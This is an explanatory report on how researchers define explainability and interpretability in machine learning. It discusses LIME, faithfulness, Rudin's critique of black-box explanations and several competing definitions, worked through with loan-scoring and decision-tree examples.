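# Explainability and interpretability in machine learning, and their application to generative models

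## What does it mean to understand a machine-learning model?

Explainability and interpretability are researchers' most common terms for the aim of making machine-learning systems understandable to people. Some researchers treat them as synonyms, while others distinguish between them. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference with a car whose "check engine" light has come on. One answer to the question "why?" is that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel. Another is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The first answer describes the process that switched on the light, and the second tells the driver what the light means. The driver can follow the second without knowing anything about fuel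 flow.

Broniatowski calls the fuel-flow answer an explanation and the advice an interpretation. This report follows that usage: explainability is the capacity to account for why a model behaved as it did, and interpretability is the degree to which a person can make sense of that behaviour and check it against what they know. The terms have no standard definitions, and many authors reverse these meanings. *Terminology*, an undated page from an online course, ties interpretability to a model's internal mechanics, which Broniatowski roughly associates with explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) distinguishes the terms but then uses them interchangeably, as much of the literature does.

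### Trained models and their parameters

A trained model is a mathematical function: numbers go in, a calculation runs, and numbers come out. The constants in the calculation, which researchers call parameters or weights, come from data. Take a bank that wants to score loan applicants on three inputs: yearly income, existing debt (both in thousands of dollars) and years in the current job. A simple model for this is

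score = 10 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt + 2 × years in job

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 30 or more. Nobody at the bank chose these numbers. A training program started from arbitrary values, compared the resulting scores with what had happened to past loans, and adjusted the values until the scores fitted the record as closely as possible.

An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and two years in the job scores 10 + 20 − 15 + 4 = 19, and the bank turns her down. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can see why. Each thousand of debt lowers the score by one point, so she would pass if she paid off 11,000. A loan officer can also check the weights against experience, and it makes sense that debt lowers the score and income raises it. But weights are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out. If people who have spent longer in a job also tend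 to earn more, training may attribute to one input an effect that is partly due to the other.

A neural network is also a function with fitted parameters, but a far larger one. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result on. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which developers anywhere may download and run, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Reading all of its parameters at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

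Publishing a model's weights goes a long way towards algorithmic transparency, which means disclosing how the model computes its output. Someone with enough hardware can then follow every multiplication that leads from a question to an answer. The main obstacle to understanding, more than time, is that a single weight in a large network has no plain meaning, because its effect depends on a great many others. In the loan formula, by contrast, the number −1 is the effect of a thousand dollars of debt.

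*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that works out what computations a trained network performs. The difficulty, they write, is that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Networks are easier to study than brains in one respect, because researchers can observe and alter any internal state. Researchers could reasonably label a neuron "blue" if it were strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing its activity by hand moved the output towards or away from blue things. But individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, so labelling them one by one does not produce a list of ideas.

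Testing a model's outputs is not enough to understand it. Barez and colleagues note that two models can behave identically but compute their answers in very different ways. One may use a method that also works on new cases, while the other uses a shortcut that fails on them.

### Models that label and models that generate

The loan model is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, in this case "lend" and "refuse". The question "why this output?" is fairly clear for a classifier because the alternatives are known. A generative model has no such short list. It learns a probability distribution over data (roughly, how likely different texts or images are) and samples from it to produce new text, images or sound.

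Most language models do this one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The bank refused the", it might give "loan" 40 percent, "application" 25 percent and "banana" almost zero. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and because the draws are random, the same question can lead to different replies.

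In a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, a neural network learns to estimate the random noise that a program has added to training pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, like the static on an untuned television. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often several dozen times, until a clean image remains. The network also receives a written prompt at each step, which steers the result.

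### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

A person can read the same loan formula that the computer runs. Researchers call such a model intrinsically interpretable, meaning that its designers restricted its form so that people can follow it directly. Another example is a short decision tree, which reaches an answer through a few yes-or-no questions. For other models, researchers usually rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained or after it gives an output. Most techniques in the field are post hoc, according to Mumuni and Mumuni.

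The usual reason for building an opaque model and then explaining it is accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a general trade-off in which the models that are easiest to understand do worse on complex tasks, although they are competitive on simpler ones. According to Broniatowski, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that simple explanations of complex models can mislead people about how those models work, and argues that it is better to use a simple model in the first place when the stakes are high.

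That argument relies on people being able to recognise an intrinsically interpretable model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming they can. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that computes weights for how strongly each word in a text should affect the processing of the others. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that models presented as intrinsically interpretable should be tested in the same way as post hoc methods.

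Explanations can also be global, describing the behaviour of the whole model, or local, accounting for a single output. The distinction makes little difference for the loan formula, because each thousand dollars of debt lowers any applicant's score by one point. A more flexible model might give income heavy weight in most cases but no weight once debt passes a certain level. "Income matters most" would then be a fair summary of the model overall, but it would be wrong for an applicant whose debt is above that level.

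### Feature attribution and LIME

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that takes the same three inputs and returns the probability that an applicant will repay. The network returns 0.58 for the applicant above. The bank requires 0.70, and she asks why she fell short.

Perhaps the most popular technical answer is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the methods for calculating this number into families. Some methods delete or replace an input and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how steeply the output changes with a very small change in each input. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, add an input to various combinations of the others and average the difference it makes.

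Another family of methods fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the original model's behaviour around one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known example, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method can explain any model without using its internal workings.

To explain the loan network's output for one applicant, LIME would first invent several thousand similar applicants, with somewhat more or less income, debt or time in the job. It runs the network on each of them and records the probability. It then fits a simple formula, of the same type as the bank's old one, to the results, giving the most weight to the invented applicants closest to the real one. The weights in the fitted formula are the explanation. They might show that, for people close to this applicant, each extra thousand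 of debt lowers the probability by 0.02, each extra thousand of income raises it by 0.005, and another year in the job changes almost nothing, which would make debt the most important input by this measure.

Ribeiro and colleagues express the choice of formula as a minimisation. Among the candidate formulas *g*, LIME selects the one with the lowest value of

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model and π measures how close an invented case is to the real one. The term L is the error: it adds up the squared differences between *f* and *g* over the invented cases, each multiplied by its closeness π. The term Ω is a penalty for complexity. It is there because a formula with hundreds of weights defeats the reader, however simple its form. When the input is a text or an image, the software drops words or greys out patches of the picture, and the explanation lists only a limited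 number of words or patches.

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts held out of training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. In the terms set out above, the list of words supplied the explainability, and the interpretability lay in the fact that people who knew something about religion could see at once from the list that the classifier had learned the wrong thing.

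The surrogate is reliable only close to the case in question. In the loan example, the fitted formula implies that paying off 6,000 of debt would add 0.12 and lift the applicant to the required 0.70. But the network's output may stop rising once her debt falls below 12,000, in which case she gains only 0.06 and the bank refuses her again at 0.64. Broniatowski similarly objects that LIME describes a different, simpler model whose results merely correlate with those of the original. In one well-known case, a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. LIME revealed the mistake but did not show how the classifier would perform on pictures without snow.

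The explanation also depends partly on chance, because the software draws the invented cases at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some have turned out to be insensitive to the parameters of the model they are meant to explain. Even a sound attribution identifies only which inputs matter, not how the model uses them. Barez and colleagues still recommend these methods for debugging and first checks, and the newsgroup example supports this recommendation. Using them to promise a rejected applicant that a particular change will win approval is much riskier.

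### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong and still persuade people. Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. If the bank wrote to the applicant that she had not been in her job long enough, most people would find the reason sensible. But if the network's output barely depended on time in the job, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

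A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it gives people no reason to investigate further. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that such an explanation may be the worst case here, since it has legal consequences.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to rate it, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right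 and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with odd-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect. Sun accordingly counts utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

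Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and will depart from the model on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. LIME allows a partial answer, since the error on the invented cases estimates how well the surrogate imitates the network around one applicant. But this error only measures agreement in outputs, and a short formula can match the network's results for a few thousand similar applicants while calculating them quite differently.

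## Why do researchers define explainability and interpretability in contradictory ways?

The definitions conflict mainly because researchers wrote them to solve different problems. One author wanted to test a loose claim about linear models, and another wanted to keep certain models out of the courts. Researchers have never agreed on standard definitions. In their 2023 manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, which lists 27 open problems in explainable AI, Longo, Brcic and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how researchers should use the field's terms.

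### Lipton's kinds of transparency

Researchers often claimed that linear models, such as the bank's loan formula, are interpretable and that deep neural networks are not. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examined this claim and found that papers made it without defining "interpretable". The papers also gave different reasons for wanting interpretability. In Lipton's view, these reasons all involved a gap between the score that training optimises and what people care about in practice.

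One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, which was correct for the training data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, removing the reason their risk was low. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

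Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc interpretation, which extracts useful information without necessarily showing how the model works. He divides transparency into three kinds.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. In Lipton's strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A large model can still require few steps. For example, a decision tree with 20 questions in a row can have more than a million end points, but following one applicant through it takes only 20 steps.

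Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation, as the weight on debt does in the loan formula. This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton adds that a weight can look intuitive and still be fragile. For example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

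Lipton's third kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data. No such proof existed for deep learning when he wrote.

Later papers kept the term "algorithmic transparency" but changed its meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a finished model generates an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its category. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton with the three categories but defines algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical process from input to output. A neural network with published weights would arguably meet that definition, although it fails Lipton's test. Outside discussions of Lipton, the term is best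 read in the wider sense.

Whether the claim about linear models is true therefore depends on which meaning of interpretability is used. Lipton accepts it for algorithmic transparency, as he defines the term. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is no longer simulatable, and one with heavily processed inputs is no longer decomposable. A linear model often needs such inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can work from nearly raw data that people recognise. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which meaning they intend and show that the model satisfies it.

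### Definitions for testing and for audit

Lipton analyzed the meaning of "interpretability", and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted to make it measurable. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms that a person can understand. This makes explaining part of interpretability, and they give "explainability" no separate meaning. They also admit that nobody has a formal definition of explanation. They objected that researchers were simply declaring some types of model, such as rule lists, interpretable and then competing to make them more accurate.

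Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evidence for interpretability. The most direct is an experiment with real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A cheaper one gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input. The cheapest replaces people with a formal proxy, such as the number of rules in a list. They consider this most suitable after experiments with people have validated the type of model, but allow that it may also suit methods at an early stage or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

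Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that the need for interpretability arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A postal-code sorter does not need it, because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Statisticians can quantify the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but not a consideration that the designers left out. For instance, a clinical system might aim for the best cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will keep taking the treatment. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice the omission.

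Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, were concerned about mistrust of systems that had begun to make decisions about people. They judge an explanation on two scales, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system's internals in a way people can understand, so the description must be simple and use "a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user". It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

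The owner of a neural network can always explain it completely and accurately by revealing every parameter and operation. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and roughly ten billion operations for a single picture. That much detail is useless to nearly everyone, but a one-sentence summary leaves out too much. Gilpin and colleagues therefore recommend that systems offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and that researchers judge an explanation method by how it performs at all of them. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations.

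Gilpin and colleagues conclude that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that interpretable models are not always explainable. In their view, an explainable model must also be able to answer relevant questions about its decisions and withstand an audit.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the two terms for rival approaches. Interpretable machine learning means restricting a model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about its subject. A designer might require, for example, that a predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. Explainable machine learning means leaving a black box in place and building a second model to imitate it. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that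 its owner keeps secret. Rudin offers no all-purpose definition of interpretability, since what people can follow varies from one field to another. She aims to change practice in areas such as criminal justice and medicine.

Her central objection is that the second model, a simpler imitation of the black box, cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, nobody would need the black box. If the second model agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has reason to distrust them all.

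Rudin argues that an explanation can be wrong even if it closely matches a system's outputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the system's outputs fairly well but misdescribe its calculation. Gilpin and colleagues cite the same investigation as evidence of biased predictions. The two readings are compatible, because a system can put a racial group at a disadvantage without taking race as an input.

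Some explanations also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's output. Rudin shows a picture of a dog whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them.

Other objections are practical. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and courts instruct judges to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The system also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype one percent of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. A transparent model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

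Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, the usual defence of black boxes, particularly when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most one percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. For predicting arrests, she reports that a list of three rules is as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. It treats young men and young women differently, and a defendant's lawyer can see this and challenge it.

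### Replies to Rudin

The accuracy argument is strongest for the kind of data that Rudin worked with. When a simple model performs as well as an opaque one, as she reports for COMPAS, there is little reason to use the opaque one. She acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. A list of three rules cannot write a letter or recognise a face, and her argument for replacing the black box is much weaker for tasks where no simple model performs as well.

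Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that are themselves imitation models. "The score ignores the seriousness of the current charge" is a different type of explanation, and it can be exactly true of COMPAS even though it leaves out almost the whole calculation. Gilpin and colleagues' scale of completeness allows for explanations like this, which are incomplete but not wrong.

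*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can gain knowledge by interpreting an opaque model, provided that they check the interpretation against empirical evidence. Oh compares this to the way human experts often perform reliably and rationalise their decisions afterwards. Lipton had made a similar comparison, arguing that nobody can read the algorithm in a doctor's brain, so if people count as interpretable at all, it is in the post hoc sense. He also warned that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that disguised racial or gender discrimination, and developers could produce equally misleading explanations of a model, on purpose or by accident. Oh's defence depends on an empirical check that is often possible in a laboratory but usually unavailable to a defendant in court.

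*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) agrees with much of Rudin's criticism but proposes a different solution. It concludes that most available methods produce, at best, explanations that are reliable for one case but misleading about the model as a whole. But research in philosophy and the social sciences suggests that people who ask "why?" want a selective explanation anyway. They want to know why this happened instead of a particular alternative, and to be able to ask further questions. The paper therefore recommends interactive post hoc methods that help people contest a decision.

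That kind of exchange is still necessary when a model is readable. Lipton points out that long rule lists and deep trees can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even with a short rule list, someone has to tell the defendant which rule applied and what it means for the case.

### Newer definitions

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems, quoted three published pairs of definitions that disagree, and proposed their own. In their definitions, explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what that audience knows about the subject. For example, a list of the words in a medical record that influenced a model's output might help a programmer find a fault but mean nothing to the patient. Broniatowski's report for NIST (2021)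 drew a similar distinction based on experimental psychology.

The philosopher David Chalmers also divides the words by audience, but in a different way. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he uses "explainability" for explanation to ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. He uses "interpretability" in the narrow sense for explanation to theorists, which is often highly technical. He makes this distinction to set explainability aside, because his subject is whether researchers can describe an AI system's internal states as something like beliefs and goals. On his usage, the finding that a network stores a fact in a certain set of weights belongs to interpretability, even if no user could understand it. Chalmers also suggests that "interpretability" may first have meant designing models that are easy to interpret,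 which would explain some of the confusion.

Physicists also use the distinction to judge whether a model has learned any physics. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. The paper gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its true value or is set to 1. Recognizing that the second version is wrong requires knowledge of the world.

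This gives four possible combinations:

- Newton's law, like a shallow decision tree with meaningful inputs, is both interpretable and explainable.
- Some models are interpretable but not explainable. Researchers can inspect the visual patterns that a layer of an image network responds to, for example, and still be unable to relate them to anything physical.
- Gambhir and colleagues place proprietary language models among those that are neither, since users have no access to the inside.
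- The remaining combination, explainable but not interpretable, does not exist in their view.

They test the last claim on hard cases, including a particle physics calculation with nearly impossible integrals. Physicists cannot follow the whole calculation, but they can identify how the result changes with the strength of the force and explain that part from theory, so some interpretation came first. The examples are instructive, but they could hardly have contradicted the claim, because it follows from a definition of explainability that already refers to a model someone has interpreted. The claim also requires only "some degree" of interpretability, and almost any model that people can run and observe will meet that condition.

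The four categories are less clear in practice. Gambhir and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the models that are neither interpretable nor explainable. Yet they also describe how its design uses the fact that parts of a protein lying close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation, and they treat this knowledge as helping to explain its predictions. Both properties seem to be matters of degree, which four categories do not capture well.

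### How the terms relate, and how practitioners use them

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts the literature into three positions. Some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability and argue that a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others, including Gilpin and colleagues, hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but not the other way round. Surveys and applied papers often use the two words interchangeably. Zhong also gives a pair of definitions close to Saeed and Omlin's.

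The first two positions are less opposed than they look. If interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, then every explainable model must be interpretable, as Gilpin and colleagues maintain. The disagreement is over whether transparency is sufficient for explainability. People who think a readable model explains itself believe it is, while those who expect an explanation to answer a user's questions do not.

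| Author | Explainability | Interpretability | Which depends on which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | No separate definition | Several ideas: three kinds of transparency, and post hoc interpretation | Explanations are one route to interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No separate definition | Ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human | Interpretability includes explaining |
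| Gilpin and colleagues | Giving reasons for behaviour that people can question and audit | Describing internals in terms the user understands | Explainability requires interpretability |
| Rudin | Imitating a black box with a second model | Restricting a model's form so that it is useful or fits domain knowledge | Neither: they are rival approaches |
| Saeed and Omlin | Giving an audience insights that meet a need | How far those insights make sense to that audience | Interpretability presupposes an explanation |
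| Chalmers | Explanation for ordinary people | Explanation for theorists | Neither: the audiences differ |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Connecting a model with domain knowledge | Understanding a model's structure | Explainability requires some interpretability |

People who apply these methods at work are also divided. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues approached 94 specialists in language technology and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. The participant table lists ten people from industry and five academics, but the discussion of limitations gives the split as nine and six.

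Seven of the 15 considered the two terms interchangeable. Yet ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output, regardless of its internals, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its internals. At least five people must have given both descriptions. The shared meaning of "explainability" fits Saeed and Omlin's definition fairly well, but that of "interpretability" does not, because knowledge of a model's internals may not make sense to the person affected by its output.

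Dhaini and colleagues found that the industry specialists used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics, but they interviewed only a handful of academics, so this is weak evidence. Most interviewees wanted common definitions. Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper.

The interviews also provide evidence on the dispute over post hoc methods. All 15 specialists used methods that alter the input and observe the effect, such as LIME or SHAP, a popular Shapley method. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals, which supports Rudin's low opinion of such tools. But a common complaint was that models designed to be explainable often perform worse, which suggests that the trade-off she calls a myth is a real problem for people who work with text. Interviews with 15 volunteers cannot show how common either experience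 is, and Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages.

### One decision tree under four definitions

Suppose the bank buys data from a supplier that has replaced the column names with codes. A training program uses the data to produce a short decision tree. If V3 is above 0.4, the bank refuses the loan. Otherwise, if V7 is below 12, it refuses. Otherwise, it lends. It is easy to work out that an applicant with a V3 of 0.3 and a V7 of 15 gets the loan, but the loan officer doesn't know what V3 and V7 measure.

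By Lipton's definitions, the tree is simulatable but not decomposable, because its inputs are anonymous. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on the program that trained it, so this cannot be determined from the tree alone. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes one program that produces provably minimal trees, which would give its users the kind of guarantee Lipton had in mind.

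By Gilpin and colleagues' definition, the tree is a complete description of itself, since anyone can use it to predict every decision. But the description is not interpretable, because "V3" means nothing to the loan officer. And since Gilpin and colleagues hold that explainable models are always interpretable, the tree is not explainable either.

The remaining two verdicts directly contradict each other. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability by a model's structure, regardless of anyone's knowledge of the subject. By their definitions, the tree is interpretable but not explainable. Saeed and Omlin make interpretability depend on knowledge of the subject. For them, the tree is explainable, at least to a programmer who needs to trace why the software refused someone, but not interpretable to the loan officer. Gambhir and colleagues say this combination does not exist.

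Researchers on all sides agree that a person can follow the tree's calculation but cannot tell what it is about, and all four definitions are consistent with both facts. If the supplier sends a key showing that V3 is the share of income spent on debt and V7 is the number of months in the current job, the loan officer can check both rules against experience. The key changes the verdicts that depended on the missing names, even though the tree stays the same.

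*Interpretability in ML*, a post on a research forum, describes a trained tree of this kind that sorts images of digits by checking the brightness of at most three pixels per image. The tree is easy to follow, but the post's author could not see why training had picked those pixels. A tree of the same size that used recognisable properties, such as the number of corners in a digit, made more sense but was less accurate.

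### The case for dropping or merging the terms

The philosopher Maya Krishnan comes close to concluding that researchers might do better without these words if they can mean nearly anything. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) first argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of rules, captures it.

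Krishnan's second argument is that interpretability is usually a means to some further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People who treat it as the problem have mistaken one possible solution for the problem itself. A bank that wants to know whether it refuses women more often than men with the same repayment record can compare its decisions without looking inside the model. She recommends discussing the ends directly where possible.

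Others have built on this in different ways. *EIS II*, a forum post, quotes her second argument to support keeping the word and defining it broadly, by what people want to do with a model. It argues that limiting the word to the study of mechanisms would be arbitrary and hinder those goals. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond its original data and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. He considers one alternative to explaining a model, reliabilism, which is roughly the view that a good record of being right can justify relying on it.

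In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply to Krishnan that the existence of other solutions is no reason to give up on defining interpretability, especially when so many authors confuse it with related terms. They start with explanation, for which philosophers of science have several well-developed accounts. On one of these, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. Replacing one law with many smaller laws that jointly imply it makes the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still valid. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the same holds for the other main accounts, so complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand but never makes the thing being explained less explainable.

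It follows that neural networks are already explainable, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is really between accuracy and understanding. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get another that is easier to understand. It can cover all or part of the explanation, apply to all cases or only some, and be exact or approximate. LIME's short formula would count as an approximate interpretation for a small range of cases.

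The definitions used by Erasmus and colleagues make the relation between the two words unusually clear, but they also make "explainable" almost uninformative as a description of a model. Under these definitions, an applicant who receives the full list of a network's weights has received an explanation, though she cannot use it. Erasmus and colleagues can answer that she lacks an interpretation and should ask for one. Regulations and contracts that demand "explainable" systems would then need rewriting, since any network would comply.

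Defenders of interpretability can fairly reply to Krishnan's first argument that a word can be vague in general but exact in a particular use. Lipton's advice to state the intended meaning and Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments both make claims about interpretability testable, though each test covers only one sense of the word.

Her second argument is harder to answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished once people had formal criteria, without needing interpretability. But direct tests work only for dangers that someone has thought of. Nobody had a test for whether a pneumonia model treated the effect of good care as an effect of asthma, or whether a classifier of religious posts relied on the word "Posting". People found those faults because they could see what the models used and knew enough about the subject to recognize that it was wrong.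 Krishnan's advice is sound when the goal is clear enough to check, but when the designers have not fully specified the problem, looking for reasons that make no sense is one of the few ways to find out what is missing.

This answer justifies the practice without requiring two words. The argument for keeping both is that following the coded tree's calculation is different from making sense of its rules. The supplier's key made the rules understandable but did not change how well the calculation could be followed. An author who merges the terms will need another way to mark that difference.

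## How does describing a mechanism differ from giving an output meaning?

The loan officer could follow the coded decision tree but could not tell what its rules were about. Broniatowski bases his definitions on a similar distinction. In his account, an explanation of how a system produced an output has to match the implementation (the code, parameters and calculations that ran). An interpretation of the output has to fit the system's purpose and the knowledge and values of the person who has to decide what to do.

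One of his examples is a program that sorts job applicants using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes using the training examples nearest the boundary between them. To explain why the program labeled an applicant "not eligible", a developer could say that it treated certain past candidates as minimally acceptable and that this applicant's qualifications were weaker overall than theirs. A fuller explanation would give the parameters. But the employer wants to hire on merit, and if the program actually sorts people by age or race, it fails at that purpose no matter how well the developer can explain the calculation.

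Broniatowski also borrows a scheme from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers think about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Applied to a bank, the scheme has five levels, from top to bottom: the purpose (recommending loans), the calculation of a credit score, the neural network that calculates it, the computation that runs the network, and the physical machines. Asking "how?" leads down a level, and asking "why?" leads up, so the same fact can be part of a mechanism or part of a purpose, depending on the question. The credit score, for example, is part of the mechanism for someone asking how the bank recommends loans, and part of the purpose for someone asking why it uses the network.

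### Fuzzy-trace theory

The psychological basis for the distinction is fuzzy-trace theory, Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once, including a verbatim representation of the exact wording or number and gist representations of its essential meaning. Someone who reads that the chance of rain is 6 percent may store both "6 percent" and "essentially no chance of rain".

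According to the theory, people form gists alongside the verbatim detail rather than deriving them from it, so more detail need not produce more meaning. When deciding, they also prefer the least precise representation that still separates the options. The simplest gists are categories, such as "some" and "none". If two options fall into the same category, people move to an ordering, such as "more" and "less", and use exact figures only if the ordering doesn't separate the options either.

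Broniatowski illustrates this with four invented models for detecting malicious accounts on a social media platform, with accuracies of 26.7, 52.4, 73.2 and 90.7 percent. The two classes are equally common, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. An expert sees at once that the model with 52.4 percent has "essentially no" accuracy. The expert also notices that reversing all the answers of the model with 26.7 percent would make it right 73.3 percent of the time. A novice who ranks the models by the raw numbers would put that model last and miss this.

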